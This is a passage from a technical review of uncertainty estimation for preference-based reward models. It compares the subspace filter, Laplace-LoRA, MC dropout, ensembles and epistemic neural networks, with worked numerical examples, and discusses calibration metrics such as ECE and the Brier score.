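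| Numbers stored | 16.8 million | About 5 million | 40,000 for the covariance, 1.1 million for the directions |
| Work after a new answer | Refit the final weights and rebuild the Hessian | Retrain the adapters and recompute the curvature | Update the mean and covariance once |
| Work to score a response | One forward pass | One forward and one backward pass | One forward pass per sampled network |
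| What has no uncertainty | All earlier layers | The original weights | Any change outside the 200 directions |

Laplace-LoRA keeps the adapter weights' full prior variance in any direction of the curvature it discards, whereas the filter gives zero variance to every direction outside its subspace. The filter can therefore assign little uncertainty to an unfamiliar behaviour's reward if that reward depends mainly on directions in which the weights didn't move while the network was learning from the first eight comparisons.

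The largest networks tested with the filter had about 2 million weights. For images, Zhou and Biyik trained a larger network on 150 comparisons, then froze most of it and filtered only the small part that outputs the reward. They leave open whether the method would work for reward models the size of large language models, and suggest adapter-based subspaces as future work. Storing 200 directions would take 5.6 terabytes for 7 billion weights, but 4.8 gigabytes for 6 million adapter weights. ScalaBL's random vectors contain only about 500 numbers in a 7-billion-parameter model, so a filter over them would need a covariance matrix with about 250,000 entries.

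## Does dropout give a posterior over rewards?

MC dropout reuses the random masks that many networks already have during training and treats each mask as one sample of the reward function. This makes it very easy to set up, and unlike Laplace-LoRA and the subspace filter, it doesn't have to compute or store a covariance. However, researchers disagree about whether the spread of these samples is a posterior.

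### From masks to a spread of rewards

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting. At each training step, the algorithm sets each unit in a layer to zero with probability $p$, the dropout rate. It usually multiplies the remaining units by $1/(1-p)$ so the average input to the next layer stays the same. Engineers normally switch dropout off after training. MC dropout (for "Monte Carlo", estimation by random sampling) leaves it on, scores the same behaviour under many masks (random choices of which units to zero), and reports the mean and standard deviation of the scores.

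Suppose a reward model has dropout only on its final features $\phi$, which have weights $w$. With $p = 0.5$, $w = (1, 2)$ and $\phi = (1, 1)$, there are four equally likely masks. They give rewards of 6, 4, 2 and 0, with mean 3 and variance 5. In general,

$$\mathrm{Var}[r] = \frac{p}{1-p} \sum_j w_j^2 \phi_j^2.$$

Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed treating this spread as a measure of uncertainty. They used 1,000 masks to draw smooth plots and found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate. Their dropout rates ranged from 0.005 in networks with 50 hidden units to 0.5 in an image classifier. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, applied the method to rewards. They trained a network on comparisons between recorded trajectories, with dropout on its last layer, and passed each trajectory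 through the network several times to get a distribution over returns.

### One mask for both behaviours

A sample from a posterior over reward functions is a complete reward function. In the Bradley–Terry likelihood that Brown and colleagues use, the same function scores every step of both trajectories. A dropout sample must therefore use the same mask for every step of both trajectories. Ordinary dropout draws a new mask for every input, so a reward model that scores one state at a time gets a new mask at every step.

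Drawing a new mask at every step makes the uncertainty of a return too small. Suppose a trajectory has 25 steps, all with the features above. A single mask shifts all 25 rewards together, so the return has a standard deviation of 56. With a separate mask for each step, the shifts partly cancel and the standard deviation is only 11.

Using different masks for the two trajectories usually has the opposite effect on the gap. Every reward function gives a gap of zero between a behaviour and itself, but separate masks give that gap a variance of 5 + 5 = 10. If the second behaviour has features (1, 0) instead, the variance of the gap is 4 with a shared mask and 6 with separate ones.

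Shin and colleagues choose questions using a disagreement score, $f(1-f)$, where $f$ is the fraction of samples in which A beats B. If A and B are scored with separate dropout masks, $f$ no longer measures the fraction of reward functions that rank A above B, because each sample compares A's reward under one function with B's reward under another. Training should also use the same mask for both, so that the loss for each comparison comes from a single reward function.

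### Dropout as variational inference

Gal and Ghahramani argue that ordinary dropout training already fits an approximate posterior. Their argument has five steps:

1. Switching off a unit has the same effect as setting its outgoing weights to zero. A random mask therefore turns a weight matrix $M$ into a random matrix, and $M$ and $p$ together define a distribution $q$ over networks.
2. Variational inference looks for the $q$ closest to the posterior by minimising $-\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D \mid \theta)] + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{prior})$.
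3. A single random mask per comparison gives an unbiased estimate of the first term. That estimate is the usual cross-entropy loss, computed with dropout on.
4. If the prior on the weights is Gaussian with variance $1/\lambda$, the KL term is approximately $\frac{(1-p)\lambda}{2}\lVert M\rVert^2$ plus a term that doesn't depend on $M$. This is the familiar penalty on large weights.
5. Dropout training with a weight penalty therefore minimises the variational objective, and drawing a mask at prediction time draws a sample from $q$.

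Dropout predicted better than two specialised Bayesian methods on nearly all of the ten regression datasets tested. The predictive distribution in these tests includes measurement noise as well as the spread across dropout masks, so a good score doesn't show that the spread across masks is the right size.

The KL term in step 4 is undefined under a Gaussian prior. In $q$, each unit's outgoing weights are either all zero or exactly equal to the trained values. A Gaussian prior gives any such exact setting zero probability, and the KL divergence isn't defined when $q$ gives positive probability to something that has none under the prior. *Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) examines two repairs, which are adding a little Gaussian noise to $q$ and restricting the weights to a fine grid. In both cases the divergence goes to infinity as the noise or the grid spacing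 shrinks, but subtracting a constant that doesn't depend on the trained weights leaves the same finite objective, called the quasi-KL divergence. Its gradients match those of ordinary dropout training, so the undefined KL term doesn't invalidate the algorithm.

However, the repaired objective is no longer a lower bound on the model evidence. Hron and colleagues warn that using it to choose settings such as the prior's variance may favour values that suit the approximation instead of the data. They raise a more serious problem for a variant that multiplies units by Gaussian noise, because its proposed prior generally leaves no valid posterior to approximate, even for logistic regression with a single answer.

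### The variance that does not shrink

The variance formula does not include the number of comparisons. If the weights stay at (1, 2), the variance in the first example is 5 after both ten comparisons and ten million, whereas a true posterior narrows as comparisons accumulate. *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks* (2016) warns that the dropout rate effectively fixes the uncertainty in advance.

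Ian Osband criticised dropout as a posterior in 2016, and *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) stated the problem as a lemma. If you copy every item in the training set a thousand times, the average loss doesn't change. With the same weight penalty, the best weights and the dropout distribution therefore stay the same too, even though a Bayesian who received a thousand times as many answers would be far more certain.

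Training adjusts the weights to both the data and the dropout rate, but this adjustment doesn't necessarily move the spread towards the posterior. Gal and Ghahramani observed the adjustment in one experiment, where networks with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 ended up with almost the same uncertainty.

The earlier example with a standard normal prior on a single reward gap shows why. If one feature accounts for the whole gap and the dropout rate is 0.5, half of the masks remove the feature and give a gap of 0. The feature's weight matters only under the other half, where its best value is the MAP estimate. That estimate was 0.88 both after three straight wins and after the ten thousand comparisons, so in both cases dropout gives gaps of 0 and 0.88 with equal probability. The standard deviation under dropout is therefore 0.44 both times, while the posterior standard deviation fell from 0.80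 to 0.02.

Osband and colleagues' lemma keeps the weight penalty fixed relative to the average loss, while in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation the penalty becomes relatively weaker as data accumulate. Even with this weakening penalty, increasing the three wins to six raises the MAP estimate to 1.29 and the dropout standard deviation from 0.44 to 0.65, although the posterior narrows.

The spread also depends on how many features contribute to the gap. If 64 identical features each contribute an equal part of the 0.88 gap, the standard deviation at a rate of 0.5 is 0.055 instead of 0.44. Dropout training favours dividing the gap among many features because noise in the gap raises the expected loss. A wide network's rewards can therefore look more certain than a narrow one's after training on the same comparisons.

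### Tuning or learning the dropout rate

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept much of this criticism. They call the behaviour at a fixed rate a degeneracy: the network can reduce its uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which it also needs to fit the data. Their remedy is to learn $p$ together with the weights. When $p$ can change, the KL term for a layer with $K$ units must include a part that ordinary dropout can ignore:

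$$\frac{(1-p)\lambda}{2}\lVert M\rVert^2 - K\,H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$, so this part pulls the rate towards one half, while the data usually pull it towards zero because masks make the answers harder to fit. Gradient methods can't adjust the rate of an on-off mask directly, so Gal and colleagues replace each mask value with a number between 0 and 1 that is nearly always close to either end of that range.

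In the example with one feature, the best dropout rate is $p = 1/(1+R)$ if the fitted gap accounts for the answers $R$ times as well as a gap of zero, after allowing for the prior. The table gives the standard deviation of the gap under each method.

| Wins for A | Posterior | Dropout, rate 0.5 | Learned rate | Dropout, learned rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 71 of 100 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
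| 7,068 of 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.44 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Learning the dropout rate makes the spread shrink, but far too quickly, so that after 100 comparisons it is about 20 times too narrow. The dropout distribution contains only two possible gaps, zero and the fitted value. Once the answers rule out zero, only the fitted value remains, although the posterior still allows gaps from about 0.4 to 1.3.

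In a wide network the rate can fall slowly instead, because the network loses little when a single unit is missing. Gal and colleagues fitted noisy data from a straight line, using three layers of 1,024 units. The learned rates were near 0.5 with 10 data points and still between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, although the estimated epistemic uncertainty did decrease. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Yarin Gal's doctoral thesis, proves that in linear regression the best rate goes to zero as the amount of data goes to infinity. Osband and colleagues reply that such a result does not guarantee how fast the spread shrinks or how close it is to the exact posterior.

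Choosing the rate by validation is simpler and avoids relying on the variational objective, which can be misleading. In one of Gal's experiments, a rate of 0.5 scored better on that objective than no dropout, although the network without dropout predicted the test data better. But a single rate per layer can't correct the relative uncertainty of different features, because changing $p$ multiplies every variance by the same number for a given set of last-layer weights.

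In the two-feature model from the discussion of last-layer posteriors, the comparisons never tested the second feature. The posterior standard deviations of the two weights were 0.45 and 1, whereas dropout at a rate of 0.5 gives 0.48 and 0. The weight penalty has pulled the untested weight to zero, so masking it has no effect. Whatever the dropout rate, dropout therefore assigns the least uncertainty to the weight for which there is no evidence. In a real network with a weak penalty, the untested weight may stay near its random starting value, and the spread then depends on the initialisation.

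Far from the data, the uncertainty depends on the size of the activations. When Gal and Ghahramani extrapolated a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide, the uncertainty kept growing with ReLU units, whose output has no upper limit, but stayed bounded with tanh units, whose output can't exceed 1. If a network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and dropout only on that layer, its uncertainty can't peak between two groups of training data. Each $\phi_j^2$ is convex along a straight line, so the reward's variance at any point between two inputs is at most the larger of the variances at those inputs.

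### Dropout in a language-model policy

Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, use dropout without a separate reward model. They train the language model with direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy to the comparisons directly. Under a mask $m$, the reward implied by the policy $\pi_m$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

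$$r_m(x, y) = \gamma \log \frac{\pi_m(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \gamma \log Z_m(x),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before preference training and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. The last term is the same for all responses to a prompt. The spread of this reward across masks indicates which prompts and responses are worth asking people about. Mehta and colleagues chose this design because they wanted the uncertainty of the model that makes the decisions, not of a proxy for it. They tested it on GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B.

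The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens (words or parts of words), so the rule about masks applies here too. Every token of both responses should use the same mask, while the reference policy stays fixed. Drawing a new mask for each token could make the spread of a 400-token response's log-probability up to 20 times too small. Sharing a mask also makes the unknown $Z_m(x)$ cancel in the gap between the two responses' rewards. It doesn't cancel in a single response's reward, so the variance of one log-probability ratio isn't the variance of a reward.

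Treating the two responses separately loses the benefit of a shared dropout mask. *RewardUQ* does this when it bounds the gap between two rewards by adding their uncertainties, which ignores the covariance that a shared mask preserves. It credits these bounds to Mehta and colleagues, whose theoretical guarantee also doesn't cover dropout, because it applies to a version of their algorithm that estimates uncertainty with kernel regression.

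### When dropout is worth using

Dropout remains attractive when a network already uses it, because only one model has to be trained and stored, and the masked passes can run in parallel. With dropout on the last layer alone, the network computes the features once, and a formula gives the variance without sampling. Masks deeper in the network each require a full pass. If the scores are roughly normal, ten masks estimate the standard deviation to within about 24%, and a hundred to within about 7%. Turning on dropout in a network trained without it is riskier, because the variational argument applies only to weights fitted under random masks.

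A quick test of the code is to compare a behaviour with itself, which should give a gap of exactly zero under every mask. A more demanding test is to train once on a tenth of the comparisons and once on all of them. For pairs that the data cover well, a posterior's standard deviation should be about three times smaller with the full data. A third test is to score pairs that differ in some way the comparisons never tested, which should have a wider spread than familiar pairs. If they don't, the spread won't be useful for choosing which questions to ask, whatever the dropout rate.

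## What does an ensemble of reward models represent?

Ensembles of separately trained reward models are the most common way to estimate reward uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ*. The mean of the members' scores is used as the reward, and their standard deviation as its uncertainty. Each member has its own weights, unlike dropout masks, which all modify one set. How well the members' disagreement measures uncertainty depends on what makes them differ.

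### Where the disagreement comes from

Reward models trained under identical conditions can disagree widely even on the score of a plain factual answer about who created Superman, as Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan found in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025). Engineers can make members differ in several ways:

- Random seeds change the starting weights and the order of the training data. A neural network's loss has many minima, and different seeds can lead to different ones.
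- Resampling gives each member its own random selection of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, so each member misses about 37% of them. Menet, Krause and Rahimi (2026), in *POETS*, use a version for data that keep arriving. For each member, every new data point gets a random weight from a Poisson distribution with mean 1.
- Random priors give each member a different reward function to start from and penalise it for moving away. One can penalise the distance from the random starting weights, or add a fixed random network to the member's output.
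- Separate pre-training gives each member a different language model to build on.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of pre-training by pre-training five copies of the language model T5 from different seeds and fine-tuning each copy five times. This gave 25 reward models per task and model size. On familiar data, the standard deviation of accuracy across models was at most 1.2 percentage points. But two reward models with different pre-training seeds usually chose different responses in best-of-16 sampling. Models that shared a pre-training seed agreed more, so an ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed misses some of the uncertainty.

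### Cheaper ensembles

Most researchers can't afford to pre-train five language models, so their ensemble members share most of the network. The sizes below are for 4,096 features, small heads with two layers of 128 units, and rank-16 adapters on 64 square matrices.

| Members | Trained weights per member | What they can disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Linear heads | 4,096 | How much each feature is worth |
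| Small multilayer heads | 540,000 | How the features combine |
| LoRA adapters | 8.4 million | Which features to compute from the text |
| Separately pre-trained models | Billions | Also what the language model learned before seeing any comparisons |

All the heads can share one pass through the language model, whereas adapters inside the network usually need one pass each. But like a last-layer posterior, heads can't distinguish two texts with the same embedding. *RewardUQ* uses 20 multilayer heads or eight adapters.

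Adapters help with this only if they change the layers that compute the embedding. Menet and colleagues put adapters on the output layer of a language model, so an ensemble of 16 members takes 7.7% more running time and 16.8% more memory than a single member. Each member is a policy that implies a reward function, but all the members use the same features.

A small ensemble, like a small number of dropout masks, gives only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, to within about 35% with five members and 16% with 20. The weights of 20 linear heads differ in at most 19 of the 4,096 directions. If two responses differ only in the other directions, all 20 heads predict the same reward gap.

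### Why the rewards must be centred

Suppose one member gives responses A and B rewards of 2 and 1, and another gives them 12 and 11. Both predict that A wins with probability 0.73. If the second member's rewards are always 10 higher, the two agree on every comparison, yet the standard deviation is 7.1 for A's reward and 0 for the gap between A and B. *RewardUQ* adds the uncertainties of the two rewards and allows two standard deviations for each, so without centring the rewards it would put the gap anywhere between −27 and 29.

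Suppose one ensemble member scores response A higher than B by 1, and another scores B higher than A by 1. If a cautious rule ranks responses by their mean score minus the standard deviation, the constant can decide which response ranks higher.

| Constant in the second member | Rewards of A | Rewards of B | Mean minus SD, A | Mean minus SD, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
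| 10 | 1 and 10 | 0 and 11 | −0.86 | −2.28 |
| −10 | 1 and −10 | 0 and −9 | −12.28 | −10.86 |

The preferences are the same in every row, but the rule ranks A and B equally in the first, picks A in the second and B in the third. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that such constants also make the ensemble's minimum and median meaningless. In the third row, the second member supplies both minimums, so the first has no influence.

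They address this by adding a small penalty during training, proportional to $(r_{\text{winner}} + r_{\text{loser}})^2$. A pair with a gap of 1 then gets rewards of 0.5 and −0.5. The penalty must be small because it can conflict with the data when a prompt has more than two responses. If A beats B and B beats C, both sums can be zero only if A and C have equal rewards. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and notes that researchers often overlook this step.

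The penalty applies only to training prompts, so the constants can still differ on new prompts. Subtracting each member's average reward over the responses to a prompt removes the constants on new prompts too. Menet and colleagues include this subtraction in their training loss.

### Is an ensemble Bayesian?

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that an ensemble approximates averaging over the posterior. A neural network's posterior has many regions of high probability, and they argue that predictions vary more between these regions than within one. A single Gaussian approximation covers one region, but separately trained networks tend to end up in several. A few such networks can therefore estimate the average better than many samples from one region.

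They tested this on a small regression problem, using 200 long Markov chains to compute nearly exact predictions. An ensemble of 50 networks gave similar predictions, with wide uncertainty between groups of data points, where a variational Gaussian was far too confident. Adding networks brought the ensemble closer to the exact answer, but drawing more samples from the Gaussian made little difference.

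*Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) describes an ensemble's approximation to the posterior as an equally weighted mixture of single points, each at a local MAP estimate. According to *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), these points do not capture the uncertainty around each estimate. The equal weights are also an approximation, because a true posterior gives more weight to wider and better-fitting regions.

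A more basic objection is that the spread depends on training choices instead of a stated prior. For example, when linear heads are trained with a penalty on large weights, their loss has only one minimum. Heads that differ only in their seeds therefore reach the same weights if trained to convergence, and the spread is zero even after only three comparisons. Without the penalty, a weight that the comparisons never test keeps its random starting value, so doubling the scale of the starting weights doubles the apparent uncertainty about it.

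Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, reply that an ensemble does perform exact Bayesian averaging, under a prior learned from the data. The prior that makes the observed answers most probable puts all its weight on the best-fitting networks. If these networks fit equally well, the posterior is identical to that prior. This gives the averaging a Bayesian justification but doesn't fully meet the objection, because a prior that already depends on the answers can't show how much those answers should have reduced the uncertainty.

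### When the spread matches the posterior

For a linear model with Gaussian noise, there is a recipe that makes the two coincide. Let $\lambda$ be the prior precision of a weight and $I$ the information that the data add about it. Each member draws its own prior value from a Gaussian with variance $1/\lambda$, and training penalises the distance from that value with strength $\lambda$. Each member also gets a copy of the answers with fresh noise added, as large as the noise already in them. The variance across members is then

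$$\underbrace{\frac{\lambda}{(\lambda+I)^2}}_{\text{random priors}} + \underbrace{\frac{I}{(\lambda+I)^2}}_{\text{perturbed answers}} = \frac{1}{\lambda+I},$$

which is exactly the posterior variance. Applied to the two-feature model from the discussion of last-layer posteriors, where $\lambda = 1$ and $I$ is 4 for the tested weight and 0 for the untested one, the formula gives these standard deviations:

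| How the members differ | Tested weight | Untested weight |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0 | 0 |
| Perturbed answers | 0.40 | 0 |
| Random priors | 0.20 | 1 |
| Random priors and perturbed answers | 0.45 | 1 |
| Posterior, for comparison | 0.45 | 1 |

Perturbed answers supply most of the spread where there are data, and random priors supply all of it where there are none.

With preference comparisons, resampling has roughly the same effect as added noise when there are many answers, but it fails when there are very few. If A wins three comparisons out of three, every resample also contains three wins, so every member with a standard normal prior estimates the same reward gap of 0.88. Giving the members random priors raises the standard deviation of their estimates from 0 to 0.64, which is still below the posterior's 0.80.

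Published reward ensembles often use only part of the recipe. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) trained ten small multilayer heads on the frozen features of the language model Gemini Nano. Like *RewardUQ*, it penalised each head's distance from its starting weights but trained all heads on the same comparisons. In the linear example with 20 comparisons, this gives a standard deviation of 0.20 instead of 0.45. With 100 comparisons, it would give 0.05 instead of 0.22, so the overconfidence grows with the data. Multilayer heads can also settle in different minima, which may restore some of the missing spread.

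The implied prior also depends on the strength of the penalty. Dwaracherla and colleagues reduce the penalty relative to the average loss as data accumulate, which corresponds to a fixed prior. *RewardUQ* keeps it constant relative to the average loss, as in its last-layer fit, so the implied prior gets stronger with every comparison.

### What general benchmarks found

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared methods for estimating uncertainty on data that differed from the training set. In one test, they corrupted small photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five levels of severity. According to *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020), ensembles appeared to outperform several Bayesian methods. Wilson and Izmailov attribute this to the Bayesian methods exploring only one region of the posterior. When they put a Gaussian around each ensemble member, predictions on heavily corrupted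 images improved further.

Those comparisons didn't show how the exact posterior would have performed. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) approximates that posterior much more closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that uses gradients to make long moves. The run for one set of photographs took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. On images like those in the training data, the resulting 720 networks predicted better than an ensemble of 50.

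On corrupted images, however, the Markov chain samples did worst of all the methods. At high levels of corruption, even a single ordinary network did better. A likely reason is that weights on inputs that never varied in training remain as uncertain as they were under the prior. Corruption makes those inputs vary, and the random weights then disturb the rest of the network. Ordinary training with a weight penalty shrinks such weights towards zero.

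A method that predicts poorly on unfamiliar inputs can still detect that they are unfamiliar. Izmailov and colleagues used confidence to tell familiar photographs from images of house numbers. Given a random pair with one image of each kind, the chains ranked the two correctly 88% of the time and the ensemble 85%, compared with 99% for a specialised detector.

The ensemble's predictions also differed noticeably from the chains' predictions, though less than those of standard variational inference did. A single chain reached networks with diverse predictions, which suggests that some of the posterior's apparently separate regions are connected.

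*Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) combined ensembles with dropout and similar noise, which brought them closer to the posterior in several settings. But *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) found that large ordinary ensembles match or beat ensembles of Bayesian networks on data similar to their training data. None of these benchmarks included reward models.

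### Epistemic neural networks

Training an ensemble of 100 networks takes 100 times as much compute as training one. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) introduces an alternative that needs less compute. It defines an epistemic neural network as any network with an extra random input, the index $z$, that selects one plausible function. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) points out that an ensemble fits this definition, with $z$ as the number of a randomly drawn member.

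The index makes joint predictions possible, meaning probabilities for several answers at once. Suppose two comparisons both test whether annotators prefer short responses. Under one reward function, the short response wins each with probability 0.9, and under another, equally plausible one, with probability 0.1. Each comparison alone has a predicted probability of 0.5. Multiplying these gives a 0.25 chance that the short response wins both, but the correct figure is

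$$0.5 \times 0.9^2 + 0.5 \times 0.1^2 = 0.41.$$

If the short response wins the first comparison, its chance of winning the second rises to 0.82. The first answer gives 0.53 bits of information about which reward function is right, but the second adds only 0.21. A method that scores each question separately rates both as equally useful and may include both in the same batch, even though replacing one with a question about something else would provide more information. Osband and colleagues prove that a model can predict single answers well and still lead to decisions no better than random guessing, whereas accurate joint predictions guarantee nearly optimal decisions.

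Their design, the epinet, adds a small network to an existing one. For a reward model, it works as follows:

1. The main network computes its usual reward $\mu(x)$ and features $\phi(x)$.
2. The program draws $z$, a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution. Osband and colleagues used 30 numbers in their largest image experiment.
3. A small trained network takes $\phi(x)$ and $z$ and outputs a vector $m$ as long as $z$. The product $m \cdot z$ is a correction to the reward.
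4. A network with fixed random weights, which represents the prior, computes another correction $p(x,z)$.
5. The reward under this index is $\mu(x) + m \cdot z + p(x,z)$.

To score several responses under one reward function, the program uses the same $z$ for all of them. To try another function, it repeats steps 2 to 5 without running the main network again.

Training draws random indices and minimises the usual loss. The trained correction learns to cancel the fixed one where there are data, and what remains elsewhere represents uncertainty. When answers are noisy, Osband and colleagues suggest also leaving out a different random part of the data for each index, much as resampling does in an ensemble. This could matter for preferences, since the simulated annotators of Dwaracherla and colleagues gave the same answer twice only about 62% of the time.

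In the simplest version, $m$ is a matrix $M$ times the features. Without the fixed network, the variance of the reward is $\phi^\top M^\top M \phi$, the formula for a Bayesian last layer with covariance $M^\top M$. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Osband and colleagues prove that random priors and perturbed answers make the epinet converge to the exact posterior as $z$ gets longer. In the general version, $m$ also depends on $z$, so the reward need not be Gaussian. The correction is linear in $z$ only if the small network's output does not depend on $z$, although *LoRA-Ensemble* describes the correction as linear.

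On the ImageNet photograph collection, an epinet made much better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer weights in total than two of those networks. Dwaracherla and colleagues used the ensemble form for the reward model they built to choose questions. After 40,000 simulated answers, this model predicted single answers about as well as an ordinary reward model but predicted pairs of answers much better.

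## How can a reward model's uncertainty be tested?

Nobody observes the true reward, so researchers cannot directly check whether it lies within a reward model's stated uncertainty. Annotators only report which of two behaviours they prefer, and their answers are noisy. If a reward model gives behaviour A a 70% chance of being preferred to behaviour B and the annotator prefers B, the model may be wrong, or this may be one of the 30% of cases in which B should be preferred. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, point out that with one answer per question, researchers generally cannot tell how close the predicted probabilities are to the true ones without assuming something about how the answers arise. Researchers therefore test the model's uncertainty against substitutes for the true reward.

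### Substitutes for the true reward

The simplest test compares a reward model's predictions with human choices kept out of training. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained reward models on 92,858 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on another 50,719. Their largest model agreed with the annotators about 65% of the time. This test uses real preferences, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining 35% is due to noise in the annotators' answers.

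When annotators are simulated, researchers know the true probability of every answer. Control tasks have a built-in reward, so Zhou and Biyik add it up over each clip, use the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the totals into probabilities, and sample the answers from those. However, simulated annotators follow the formula by construction, and people may not.

Language tasks have no built-in reward, so a gold reward model takes its place, as in the over-optimisation experiments of Gao and colleagues. Dwaracherla and colleagues built their gold model on Gemini Pro, a much larger language model than the learner's Gemini Nano, because people's preferences may also be more complex than the learner can represent. Gleave and Irving trained a gold model on all their human data, then trained ensembles on a subset of the questions, with answers drawn from the gold model's probabilities. This design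 can miss errors that the gold and learned models share, such as overrating long answers.

A fourth option is to observe the outcome repeatedly. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) test reward models that predict whether a language model will finish a half-solved problem correctly. They have the language model finish each problem many times and count the correct answers. The equivalent for preferences is to ask several people the same question, and Fang and colleagues use public datasets that contain such answers.

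### Scoring the predicted choices

Let $q$ be the predicted probability that A wins, $p$ the true probability, and $y$ the answer, which is 1 if A wins and 0 otherwise. The log loss is the cross-entropy loss from training, averaged over the test comparisons, and the log-likelihood is its negative. The Brier score is the average of $(q-y)^2$. A lower log loss or Brier score is better, and both are lowest on average when $q = p$.

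Both scores mix the model's error with the annotators' noise. The expected Brier score for one comparison is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q-y)^2\big] = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

and only the first term is the model's fault. For the simulated annotators of Dwaracherla and colleagues, who repeated their answers about 62% of the time, the noise term averages 0.19, because two answers differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. Even a perfect reward model would score 0.19 there, while one that always predicts one half would score 0.25. Without repeated answers, one wouldn't know that 0.19 was the limit.

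The log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a model gives option A a 0.1% chance of winning a comparison and A wins, the log loss is 6.9, whereas the Brier score can't exceed 1. A few such mistakes can therefore determine which of two models has the better log-likelihood.

Expected calibration error (ECE), the measure used in the Laplace-LoRA tests, removes most of the noise by averaging. For predictions sorted into bins, with average prediction $\bar q_b$ and share of wins $\bar y_b$ in each, it is

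$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar y_b - \bar q_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions fall into bin $b$.

Suppose a reward model gives its favoured response a 0.9 probability of winning in each of ten comparisons, and a 0.6 probability in each of another ten. The favoured response wins eight of the first ten and seven of the second. *RewardUQ* counts each comparison in both orders, because a prediction of 0.9 for A over B is also a prediction of 0.1 for B over A.

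| Prediction | Count | Share of wins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.1. Preference datasets usually list the winner first, so if each pair were used only in that order, every outcome would be a win for the first response. The same predictions would then have an ECE of 0.36.

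The ECE also depends on how the predictions are binned. With two bins split at 0.5, the upper bin has an average prediction of 0.75 and a win rate of 0.75. The overconfidence at 0.9 cancels the underconfidence at 0.6, and the ECE falls to zero.

Small samples raise the ECE. A perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of 0.095 on 20 comparisons like these, because the observed frequency in ten answers rarely matches the predicted probability exactly. So the 0.1 in the example is no evidence of miscalibration. With 2,000 comparisons, the same model's average ECE would be only about 0.01.

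Park and colleagues also note that a model can get an ECE of zero by giving the same average prediction for every comparison. When each pair is counted in both orders, that prediction is one half. Such a model has a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.69, both worse than the 0.195 and 0.59 of the model in the table. For this reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which studies language models as judges, uses those two scores as its main results and ECE only as a secondary check. The choice of score can change which method looks best. On a simulated walking task, Zhou and Biyik's subspace filter had the lowest ECE, but an ensemble that chose its own questions had the lowest Brier score.

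### Comparing variance with error

None of these scores uses the variance of the reward directly. If a simulated annotator or gold model supplies the true reward, one can test the predicted variance by computing its correlation with the squared error. In preference learning, the variance and the error should both be computed for the difference between two rewards, because the zero point of a single reward is arbitrary.

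Gleave and Irving compared the variance of an ensemble's predicted probability with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predictions and the gold model's probabilities. The rank correlation between the two rose from 0.25 with three ensemble members to at most 0.36 with 42. They concluded that the ensemble's variance was a poor guide to its errors. Menet and colleagues report a near-perfect correlation between variance and squared error for their policy ensemble on molecular design, where a program computes the reward and there are no noisy preferences.

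These figures are hard to interpret without knowing what a correct posterior would score. Each squared error is a single draw, so even a correct variance predicts it only loosely. If errors are independent and Gaussian, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between variance and squared error can't exceed 0.58. The rank correlation has no such limit, but it would be only about 0.45 if two thirds of the variances lay within a sevenfold range. So 0.36 may be better than it looks. A near-perfect correlation requires errors averaged over groups or sharing a common cause.

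Correlation also doesn't measure scale, since multiplying every variance by 100 leaves it unchanged. A simple check of scale is to divide each squared error by its predicted variance and average the results. The average should be about 1.

### RewardUQ's tests of intervals

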